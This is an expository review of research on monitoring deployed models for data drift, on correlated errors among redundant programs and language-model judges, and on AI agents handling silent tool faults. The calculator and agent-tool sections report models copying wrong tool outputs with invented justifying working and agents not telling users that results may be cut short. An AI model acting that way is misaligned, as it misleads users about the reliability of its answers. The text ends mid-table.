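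Even the best method needed many images to detect a change that affected few of them. When 10% of the images had changed, testing the scores detected 25% of changes with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. In the audit at Emory University, fewer than 2% of chest X-rays were side views tagged as frontal. A drift monitor could easily miss a fault that rare, so a hospital would do better to check each image.

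Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the second set. The tests also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this does not affect accuracy.

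To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, the team trained another classifier to distinguish new images from old. People would then label the images it most confidently identified as new and check the original model's answers on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. Because the method selects the most unusual images, it can show whether the model fails on them but not how accurate the model is on average.

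### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, built a monitor for a chest X-ray model that combines the metadata, the model's scores, and a short list of numbers that a separate neural network calculates to summarise each image's appearance. Every day, it compares the previous 30 days of X-rays with a reference set from 2013.

The monitor measures how many standard deviations each item has moved from its usual value and adds the results into one score. Items that tracked the model's accuracy in earlier, labelled data get more weight. This weighting separated mild from severe losses of accuracy much more clearly than a simple average.

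The team simulated a broken filter by adding side views to a stream of frontal X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The model's accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the monitor's score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, accuracy fell to about 0.75 and the score to about −8.

This test was easy because the side views still had correct view tags. A rule that refused every image tagged as a side view would have caught each one. A harder test would have given them frontal tags, so the monitor would have had to rely on the images and the model's scores.

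In another experiment, Soin and colleagues removed the metadata and added three children's X-rays for every adult one. The monitor's score fell sharply, but the model's accuracy on pneumonia fell less, probably because pneumonia looks similar in children and adults. The researchers argue that the alarm was still correct, since regulators do not usually clear such models for use on children.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, checked whether a real change, the arrival of COVID-19, would show up in a model's accuracy or in its inputs. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. The model's average accuracy stayed roughly constant, but an MMD test that combined the model's scores with a summary of each image detected the change after a delay.

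The constant accuracy does not mean that accuracy monitoring failed, because the model apparently still detected its 14 general findings, none of which was COVID-19 itself, about as well as before. The input test checked whether the patients had changed. Doctors could notice a pandemic without software, but a less famous change could go unnoticed for longer.

Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially, comparing batches of 4,000 images. The combined test detected a batch in which an extra 5% of the images came from patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected a shift towards patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. A hospital therefore can't assume that a monitor works equally well for all its patients.

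Batch size mattered here too. With 4,000 images, the test detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it missed every increase tried. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

A hospital that knows its patients have changed can also correct a misleading measure of accuracy. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 78% of women, and the hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women because that matches its mix of patients. The check gives 90.6%. If the mix reverses and the hospital keeps the same sample, the check still gives 90.6%, although the true accuracy is now 79.4%. With an alarm on the inputs, the hospital would know to draw a new sample.

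### The sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population and caused false alerts. They also describe a concept shift, in which the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis fundamentally changed.

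Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts at Michigan and other hospitals. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

A simple monitor of the model's outputs would have detected this jump, but it could not have shown whether the alerts were wrong. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have needed attention. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. The Michigan hospital acted after nurses reported that there were too many alerts.

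Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report suspected errors, because clinicians can see when a prediction does not fit the patient. They also want hospitals to review their models before known changes, such as new laboratory tests, billing rules or record software, rather than wait for a drift alarm.

### Whether an alarm predicts a loss of accuracy

Recent studies of hospital records give mixed results. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its model predicted whether a patient would die within two weeks, and its monitor applied MMD to the model's outputs.

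| Change | Did the monitor detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| More patients from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals | Yes |
| Different balance of men and women | No |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Different number of BNP or D-dimer blood tests | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin blood test | No |
| COVID-19, whole period | No |
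| COVID-19, April 2020 only | Yes |

The shifts the monitor detected tended to coincide with lower accuracy, though not for every group. After the number of BNP tests changed, the model's accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. When the team moved a model from community to academic hospitals, accuracy on the same scale fell by 0.05 for patients over 65 but rose by 0.07 for younger patients.

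Fernández-Narro and colleagues found a similar link in the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. The largest change in the data came when the hospital adopted a new system of diagnosis codes, which changed how staff recorded illnesses but not the illnesses themselves. Models trained before the switch did worse after it. The link is statistically significant but rests on only 12 years of data, and the anonymised dates could be wrong by a year.

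An alarm can occur without a loss of accuracy for several reasons. The change may affect an input that the model hardly uses. The model may also work equally well on the new inputs, as it did on the objects photographed from the other side. Tests on very large batches detect trivial differences. With 100,000 records in each batch, a KS test at the 1% level raises an alarm for a gap of less than one percentage point between the cumulative distributions. An alarm can even follow an improvement, as *When Your Model Stops Working* acknowledges of its own monitor.

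A measure of quality can also rise while accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed sessions in which language models became less accurate after the researchers started including earlier parts of the conversation. Measures that don't require correct answers, such as how similar the replies were to one another, rose in these sessions. The replies also stayed coherent, so a monitor that checked only for drops in these measures would have missed the failure.

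Some newer monitors try to detect only harmful changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines these as changes that raise a model's expected error too far above its original level, and tests for that increase directly.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between models to detect drift. Their method creates many variants of a model's final layer that are all consistent with the training data. It then records how often the main model and the variant most different from it disagree on batches of sound data. For example, if the disagreement rate is below 6% in 95 out of 100 sound batches but reaches 15% in a new batch, the monitor raises an alarm, because the training data probably do not determine the right answers for the new inputs.

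This approach ignores many harmless changes, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change. Because all the variants learned from the same data, they can all give the same wrong diagnosis if fever no longer indicates the same illnesses as it did in that data.

### Responding to an alarm

An obvious response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining after drift alarms worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report a gain of 0.44 over a model never updated during the pandemic. That number is hard to believe, because even if the updated model had been perfect, the old one would have scored only 0.56, barely better than chance.

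*When to Retrain* (2026) found the opposite in most of its experiments, with scheduled retraining working better than retraining triggered by alarms. After an abrupt change in one real dataset, models retrained on a schedule were 88% accurate, compared with 78% for models retrained when errors passed a threshold and 62% for those that relied on a standard drift detector. Alarms did slightly better only when old patterns kept returning, and that difference could have been due to chance. The studies used different data, alarms and limits on retraining, so neither result establishes which method would work better on other systems.

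Comparing detectors by the accuracy of the models they help to update can also be misleading. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) found that models were less accurate when detectors missed changes, but could be more accurate even when detectors raised many false alarms. A detector that constantly triggers retraining may keep a model accurate even if it detects changes poorly. Counting correct alarms is also difficult, because it is usually unclear exactly when real data changed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) therefore inserts artificial changes into real data at known times.

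Retraining is also the wrong response if the data are faulty, as with the Facebook sound bug, so someone first has to find out whether the world has changed or only the data.

The most direct way to check whether accuracy has fallen is to label a random sample of recent cases. If a model is normally right 90% of the time, a sample of 200 gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to clearly show a fall to 80% but not a fall to 88%. The sample also has to include enough patients from each important group, because average accuracy can stay stable while accuracy for one group falls sharply. Many hospitals may not be set up to do this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for monitoring after release.

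The labels must come from a source that the change has not affected. Kore and colleagues warn that this may not hold when software produces the labels, for example by extracting diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If radiologists start describing a new disease in unfamiliar words, the software may misread the reports just as the model misreads the images.

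## Experiments on whether separate checkers make separate mistakes

A hospital could use a second program to check the diagnoses that software extracts from radiologists' reports. The second program is much more useful if its mistakes are independent of the first's, because it adds nothing when both misread the same reports.

To find out where real programs and models fall between these extremes, researchers have given many of them the same task and counted how often they fail together.

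### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. The expected benefit depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

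Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads a set of radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor by testing 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students worked alone and had instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

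Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that none fails on a given input is

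P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, follows in the same way, so the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this formula predicts about 127 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many and 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

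About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0 and 0.1 degrees differ by less than two parts in a million, so a comparison with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students' tests for this checked only one of the two angles. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too.

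Students who had no contact with each other made these mistakes because they all found the same parts of the problem hard. The programs that failed on the same inputs came from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain the overlap.

### Objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their own first report.

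The critics argued that students had written the programs casually and tested them too little. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' experiments, although that experiment may have used harder test cases. The critics also said their experiments had produced different results, but none of those experiments had tested independence statistically. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

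Critics also objected that the task was too small, with a specification of only six pages. Knight and Leveson answered that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less room to differ. Both tasks were small by industrial standards, so neither experiment shows how often large programs fail together.

Knight and Leveson were criticized for counting a vote as failed whenever most of the programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. They reasoned that a system that produces no answer has still failed. The criticism matters more for checking inputs than for voting. A system can often refuse an input safely, so two different wrong answers may do little harm. The number of coincident failures therefore overstates how often two checkers would agree on something false.

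Voting worked fairly well, though the critics sometimes treated the result as an attack on it. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while votes among three programs failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the votes would have failed on about one in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk about 40-fold.

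Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot settle whether separate programs make separate mistakes when the software is among the most critical. US regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so engineers cannot run two programs long enough to see whether they fail together that rarely.

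### The same task for coding agents

Cost was a major obstacle to writing a program several times, but language models have made extra versions cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with the method again. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

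On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. That ratio of 3.7 is misleadingly low next to the ratio of ten in 1986, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with it make up about 85 of the expected 115. Without that program, chance would produce about 31 coincidences, but at least 419 would still have occurred.

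Using a different agent system or language made little difference to how often two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those from different agent systems had identical failures, compared with 65% of those from the same system. The figure for pairs in different languages was also 55%.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis supports this only in part. Two of the 15 conditions caused most of the problems. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. Confusing the two is a mistake in geometry rather than the result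 of an ambiguous specification. The specification was unclear about how to compare angles in two other conditions, but those affected fewer programs.

Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. About 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting one poor program, since the other 47 averaged 173 failures. The programs by OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests had no failures. Using only those programs would therefore have worked better than voting, but nobody could have known in advance that Codex was the best agent.

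### Redundancy effectiveness

A vote among excellent programs can be very reliable even if voting adds nothing. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, therefore measure how much of the possible benefit a vote delivers:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected if independent − average reliability of its members).

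Suppose three programs are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 97.2% of the time, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. If the actual vote is right 93% of the time, the gain is 3 points, and the redundancy effectiveness is 3 / 7.2, or about 0.42.

Nogueira and colleagues applied the measure to programs that 12 models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and to 0.91 with five. These gains were less than half of what independent programs would have provided (effectiveness was 0.43 and 0.44, respectively).

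| What the programs in a vote share or vary | Three programs, same | Three programs, different | Five programs, same | Five programs, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped. But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, while votes combining it with GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.97.

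Programs can also share a fault without failing on the same inputs. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying mistake. They relied on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two such programs might disagree on one input and still give the same wrong answer on another.

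The measure treats every test as equally difficult, although some are harder for any program. Nogueira and colleagues partly allowed for this by analysing unusual inputs separately, and found that failures overlapped even more on these. This is a problem for anyone who wants a second program mainly for rare cases.

### When two language models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of answers. Two came from public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. For the third, 20 models rated how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

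Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On the first leaderboard, two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. For the CVs, the researchers measured the models' errors by comparing their ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one).

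Assuming that models pick wrong answers at random underestimates how often they would agree by chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of mistakes and the others 15% each, two models with otherwise unrelated errors will choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Part of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. Whatever the cause, someone relying on a second model has the same problem, because it will confirm the first model's error when both choose the same wrong answer.

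Agreement can also mean that the answer key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer marked wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one answer was correct. But such cases were rare, and the models also shared many real errors.

After controlling for accuracy and other known features, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. Sharing a basic design added about 8 points on the first leaderboard. These models probably share training data and methods.

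More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. This is probably because better models make fewer simple mistakes, so more of their remaining errors are on questions that mislead other models too. The pattern may not hold for every task. In the programs Nogueira and colleagues studied, the strongest models' errors overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the weaker models shared simple mistakes.

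Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct when they made the same errors it did. It underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

### The effective number of sources

Correlation can be turned into a number of equivalent independent sources. Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

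(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With m independent sources it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. If each has a typical error of 10, their average has a typical error of about 8.2, compared with 4.5 if they were independent. Adding more sources helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, which gives a limit of about 1.7 here. Shared errors set a similar limit in the beta-factor model.

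*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models' rough estimates of quantities. At that level of correlation, 30 estimates are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which by the formula makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People also disagreed on some of the items, so the majority view is not always a clear standard of truth.

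The formula is only a guide for votes, because a vote fails when most of the sources are wrong at once, and the average correlation does not determine how often that happens. For example, three sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4 between the errors of each pair, count as 1.7 effective sources. If, whenever any two are wrong, the third is too, the vote is wrong 4.6% of the time. If the three are never all wrong at once, the same correlation makes the vote wrong 13.8% of the time, which is worse than using one source.

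The effective number also depends on what the votes are for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models had an effective number of about two for matching the majority's answer, but 2.3 to 3.8 for reproducing how people's opinions were divided. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 configurations of language models that checked product data had an effective number of only 2.6, yet together they did better than any one of them.

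Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models accept or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. They found that the correlation between the models' errors can differ between good and bad cases, so a single average can hide that a panel is much worse at catching errors than at approving sound inputs. They also set the number of approvals required according to how serious it is to accept a bad case compared with rejecting a good one. This reduced errors, weighted by seriousness, by 13% compared with a simple majority, and by 16% when they also allowed for correlation. A hospital can make the first adjustment without measuring correlations, by requiring more approvals where a bad input would be dangerous.

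### A second model, a different method or different data

Asking the same model again takes the fewest resources but helps the least. Li and Hai found that repeated answers from one model were nearly identical, and that taking the majority of three answers gave almost no improvement.

A model from another company usually helps more, but the company alone doesn't predict well how much. Kohli's three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Testing candidate models on examples with known answers and counting the errors they share is a better guide. Li, Yu and Li replaced one or two strong models in small panels with individually weaker ones that overlapped less. This made the panels more diverse and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

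There is less evidence on using different methods, because most of these experiments changed the author, language or wording and let the programmers and models choose their own approach. They often chose approaches with the same flaw. Asking Kohli's nine models to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. A method that avoids the difficult step should do better. For example, a program could check whether three points fit inside a circle by trying many possible centres and measuring the distances, without using the formula that many agents got wrong. None of these studies measured how much such a change would help.

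All these experiments gave every checker the same input and assumed the input was correct, so they do not measure protection against false inputs. If a damaged blood sample gives a falsely high potassium reading, a second model might flag the reading as implausible, but only new information, such as a fresh sample, can show the patient's true level. Likewise, an AI agent learns little by repeating a check with the same faulty tool.

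## AI agents and the tools they call: audits and fault-injection experiments

Agents usually read a source through other software. For example, when a biologist asks an agent to list every structure of a certain kind in a protein database, the agent calls a wrapper, a small program that presents the database as a tool. The wrapper sends a request to the database's API, the interface other programs use to search it, and the answer returns to the agent through the wrapper.

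Information can go missing at every step. The database may hold an outdated record, the API may return only the first 1,000 matches, and the wrapper may leave out a field that its programmer thought unimportant. The agent sees only what the wrapper returns. If it checks the answer with a second wrapper that calls the same API, it will get the same 1,000 matches.

### What an output schema can check

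Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools, in 2024. Since a revision in June 2025, a tool can optionally publish an output schema, which lists the fields in its results and the type of value in each. If a tool has a schema, the server that runs it must return structured results that fit the schema, and the protocol recommends that the program receiving the results check that they do.

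These schemas catch the same kinds of fault as Google's schemas for tables, such as a missing or renamed field. For a tool that reports a company's best-selling store, the schema might require a store name from a fixed list and a revenue figure above zero. Any listed store with any positive figure would then pass, including last year's best seller.

A schema also describes what the wrapper returns, which may be less than the database holds. If the programmer left a field out of the wrapper, the schema will normally lack it too, and every result will still pass validation.

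### An audit of 15 scientific tools

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for omissions like these in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. An agent running Gemini 3 Flash read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each database, and listed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to differ. A second agent, running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, then answered questions that depended on those differences. Two authors manually checked 198 of the tests, which covered 15 databases, and confirmed 91 silent failures.

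The API caused 52 failures and the wrapper caused 25. Of the other 14, 11 arose in the database or in the agent's reading of the result, and the researchers could not trace the remaining three. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, followed by differences in how the website and the tool search, filter or rank.

EMDB, a database of molecular structures, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. An agent that receives 1,000 entries and no warning can report them as the full list. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, drops each genome's completeness and contamination scores, so the agent can't tell good genomes from poor ones.

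In another test, the agent misread a correct result. ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on how proteins bind to DNA, gives each binding site a score of −10 × log₁₀(q), where a small q means the site is unlikely to be a false discovery. The agent read a score of 500, which means a q of 10⁻⁵⁰, as a raw count.

Singh and colleagues note that the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a tool that refused access, but often did not mention that a result might be cut short.

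The researchers found the omissions by comparing the wrapper's output with the API's raw response and the website. Comparing two points in the chain shows where information disappeared. These comparisons would not reveal an error in the database, because the website, the API and the wrapper would all show it.

The 91 failures are 46% of the tests. The researchers tested cases where the documentation already suggested a problem, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often scientific tools fail. They also describe their choice of the 15 databases inconsistently, first as guided by documented problems and later as random. The audit is good evidence that these failures exist in tools scientists can use today, and that most of the failures arise before the agent does anything.

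### From a broken calculator to working agents

An agent can sometimes catch a wrong tool result by comparing it with the model's existing knowledge. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5 300 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong answer from a broken calculator. Each wrong answer had a changed digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign.

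When the calculator gave a wrong answer, the models often copied it, sometimes with invented working to justify it, and most did far worse than with no calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models also reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

A calculator is an unusually easy tool to check, because the model can do the arithmetic itself and use its own answer as a second source. Sun and colleagues found that the models more often rejected wrong answers to problems they could solve unaided. A model has no such second source when a tool reports yesterday's sales at a particular shop.

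In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested agents in the middle of longer tasks. He used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. In these tasks, agents manage files, trade shares or book travel in simulated environments. In each faulty trial, his software interfered with one tool call. Three types of fault produced an error message: the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. In the fourth, silent type, the call succeeded, but the software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

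Kraishan tested six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials and excluded the rest because the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Another model then read what the agent wrote after the call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

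| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct value | 26.8% |

If agents complain about 26.8% of results whatever the tool returns (last row), they would have made some of the complaints in the row above (58.8%) without noticing the wrong value. In the 73.2% of trials where an agent would otherwise have said nothing, the wrong value prompted a reaction about 44% of the time, or (58.8 − 26.8) / 73.2. The same calculation gives 88% for error messages. It assumes that needless complaints are equally common in both kinds of trial, which the experiment can't confirm.

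The silent faults hardly changed the final state of the environment. Runs with faults ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. The small difference doesn't show that the faults were harmless, because the measure leaves out errors in what the agent told the user, such as a wrong account balance.

Kraishan also instructed the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They caught 59.6% of the silent faults with this instruction and 60.6% without it. The warning about the calculator had worked much better, perhaps because the models given that warning had a single number to judge and no plan to carry out at the same time. Kraishan tried only one wording on one family of models, so a more specific instruction might still help.

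The judging has limits too. The judging model's labels agreed with a person's in 86% of the trials both judged. An agent that found a fault but did not mention it counted as having missed it.

### When the tools disagree

An agent with several tools can compare them, but it then has to decide what a disagreement means. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, included this in a benchmark called ToolBench-X. It has 1,106 tasks of several steps, such as working out a refund or adding up the calories in a meal, and each task has one kind of fault in its tools:

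- the documentation no longer matches what the tool does
- the request loses or changes some of its details on the way to the tool
- the tool crashes or times out
- the result arrives in an unexpected format
- the sources are incomplete or contradict each other

Five reviewers checked the tasks over 20 working days. Every task can still be solved, for example by trying again, using another tool or comparing results, but none of the 12 models solved much more than half.

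| Model | All tasks | Unexpected format | Conflicting sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.513 | 0.750 | 0.460 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.453 | 0.727 | 0.350 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.335 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.410 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.212 | 0.330 | 0.137 |

A majority vote would not settle the conflicts. In one task, the agent has to find a discount code that several merchants accept. If one merchant's list arrives incomplete, the agent can't correct it from the others, because each list describes a different shop. The agent has to realise that the list is incomplete and get the rest.

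To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the tasks. With sound tools, the models solved about 35 to 50 percentage points more of these tasks than with faulty ones. The researchers then gave each agent a second chance at the tasks it had failed. Ten more rounds of work raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for instance, reached 84% with hints and 52% with extra rounds.

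The agents therefore failed mostly because they didn't recognise the fault, since they could usually work around it once they knew what it was. The size of the gap may depend partly on the test's instructions, which allowed an agent without a hint only one unguided retry of each failed tool. Both second chances also began only after the researchers had established that the first answer was wrong, which nobody tells an agent in ordinary use.

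### The right amount for the wrong store

In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), Tao and Yin study silent faults in data analysis, using a benchmark called ToxicBench. An agent answers questions about small tables of sales, advertising campaigns, stock or clinics. When it runs a query, the query succeeds, but the researchers' software alters the result before the agent sees it. The table itself stays correct, and most tables have a dozen rows or fewer, so an agent that suspected a fault could read the whole table.

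In one example, the agent looks up the store with the highest revenue. The correct result is Store B, with $450,000, but the software changes the label to Store A and returns the same figure. Suppose the table shows $380,000 for Store A and $310,000 for a third store, C.

| Check | Result for "Store A, $450,000" |
|---|---|
| Is the revenue a positive number? | Passes |
| Is it in the usual range for a store? | Passes |
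| Is Store A one of the company's stores? | Passes |
| Is $450,000 the highest revenue in the table? | Passes |
| Does Store A's own row say $450,000? | Fails, because it says $380,000 |

The first four checks pass because each tests the store or the amount separately, and both are genuine. Only the last check tests whether the store and the amount belong together. Similarly, a chest X-ray filed under another patient's name passes range checks because the image and the name are each genuine.

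Tao and Yin first gave 118 tasks to a GPT model in three widely used agent frameworks, LangGraph, smolagents and AutoGen. With sound tool results, the agents succeeded on 92% to 99% of tasks. With altered results, success fell by 32, 39 and 26 percentage points respectively. These drops understate the effect of an altered result on an agent that receives one, because in 14% to 26% of the runs the agent never did.

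They also compared three models on a smaller set of 58 tasks, averaging over the same frameworks:

| Model | Calculations: sound results | Calculations: altered results | Labels and documents: sound results | Labels and documents: altered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 49% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 78% | 94% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 53% | 100% | 67% |

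The tasks in the last two columns include swapped labels, outdated descriptions of what a column means, and text extracts that support a wrong conclusion.

### A second attempt or a second source

An agent can respond to a doubtful result by redoing the task or checking its first answer. Tao and Yin compared these two responses using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 118 tasks, with a fault that altered only one result in each run.

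| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
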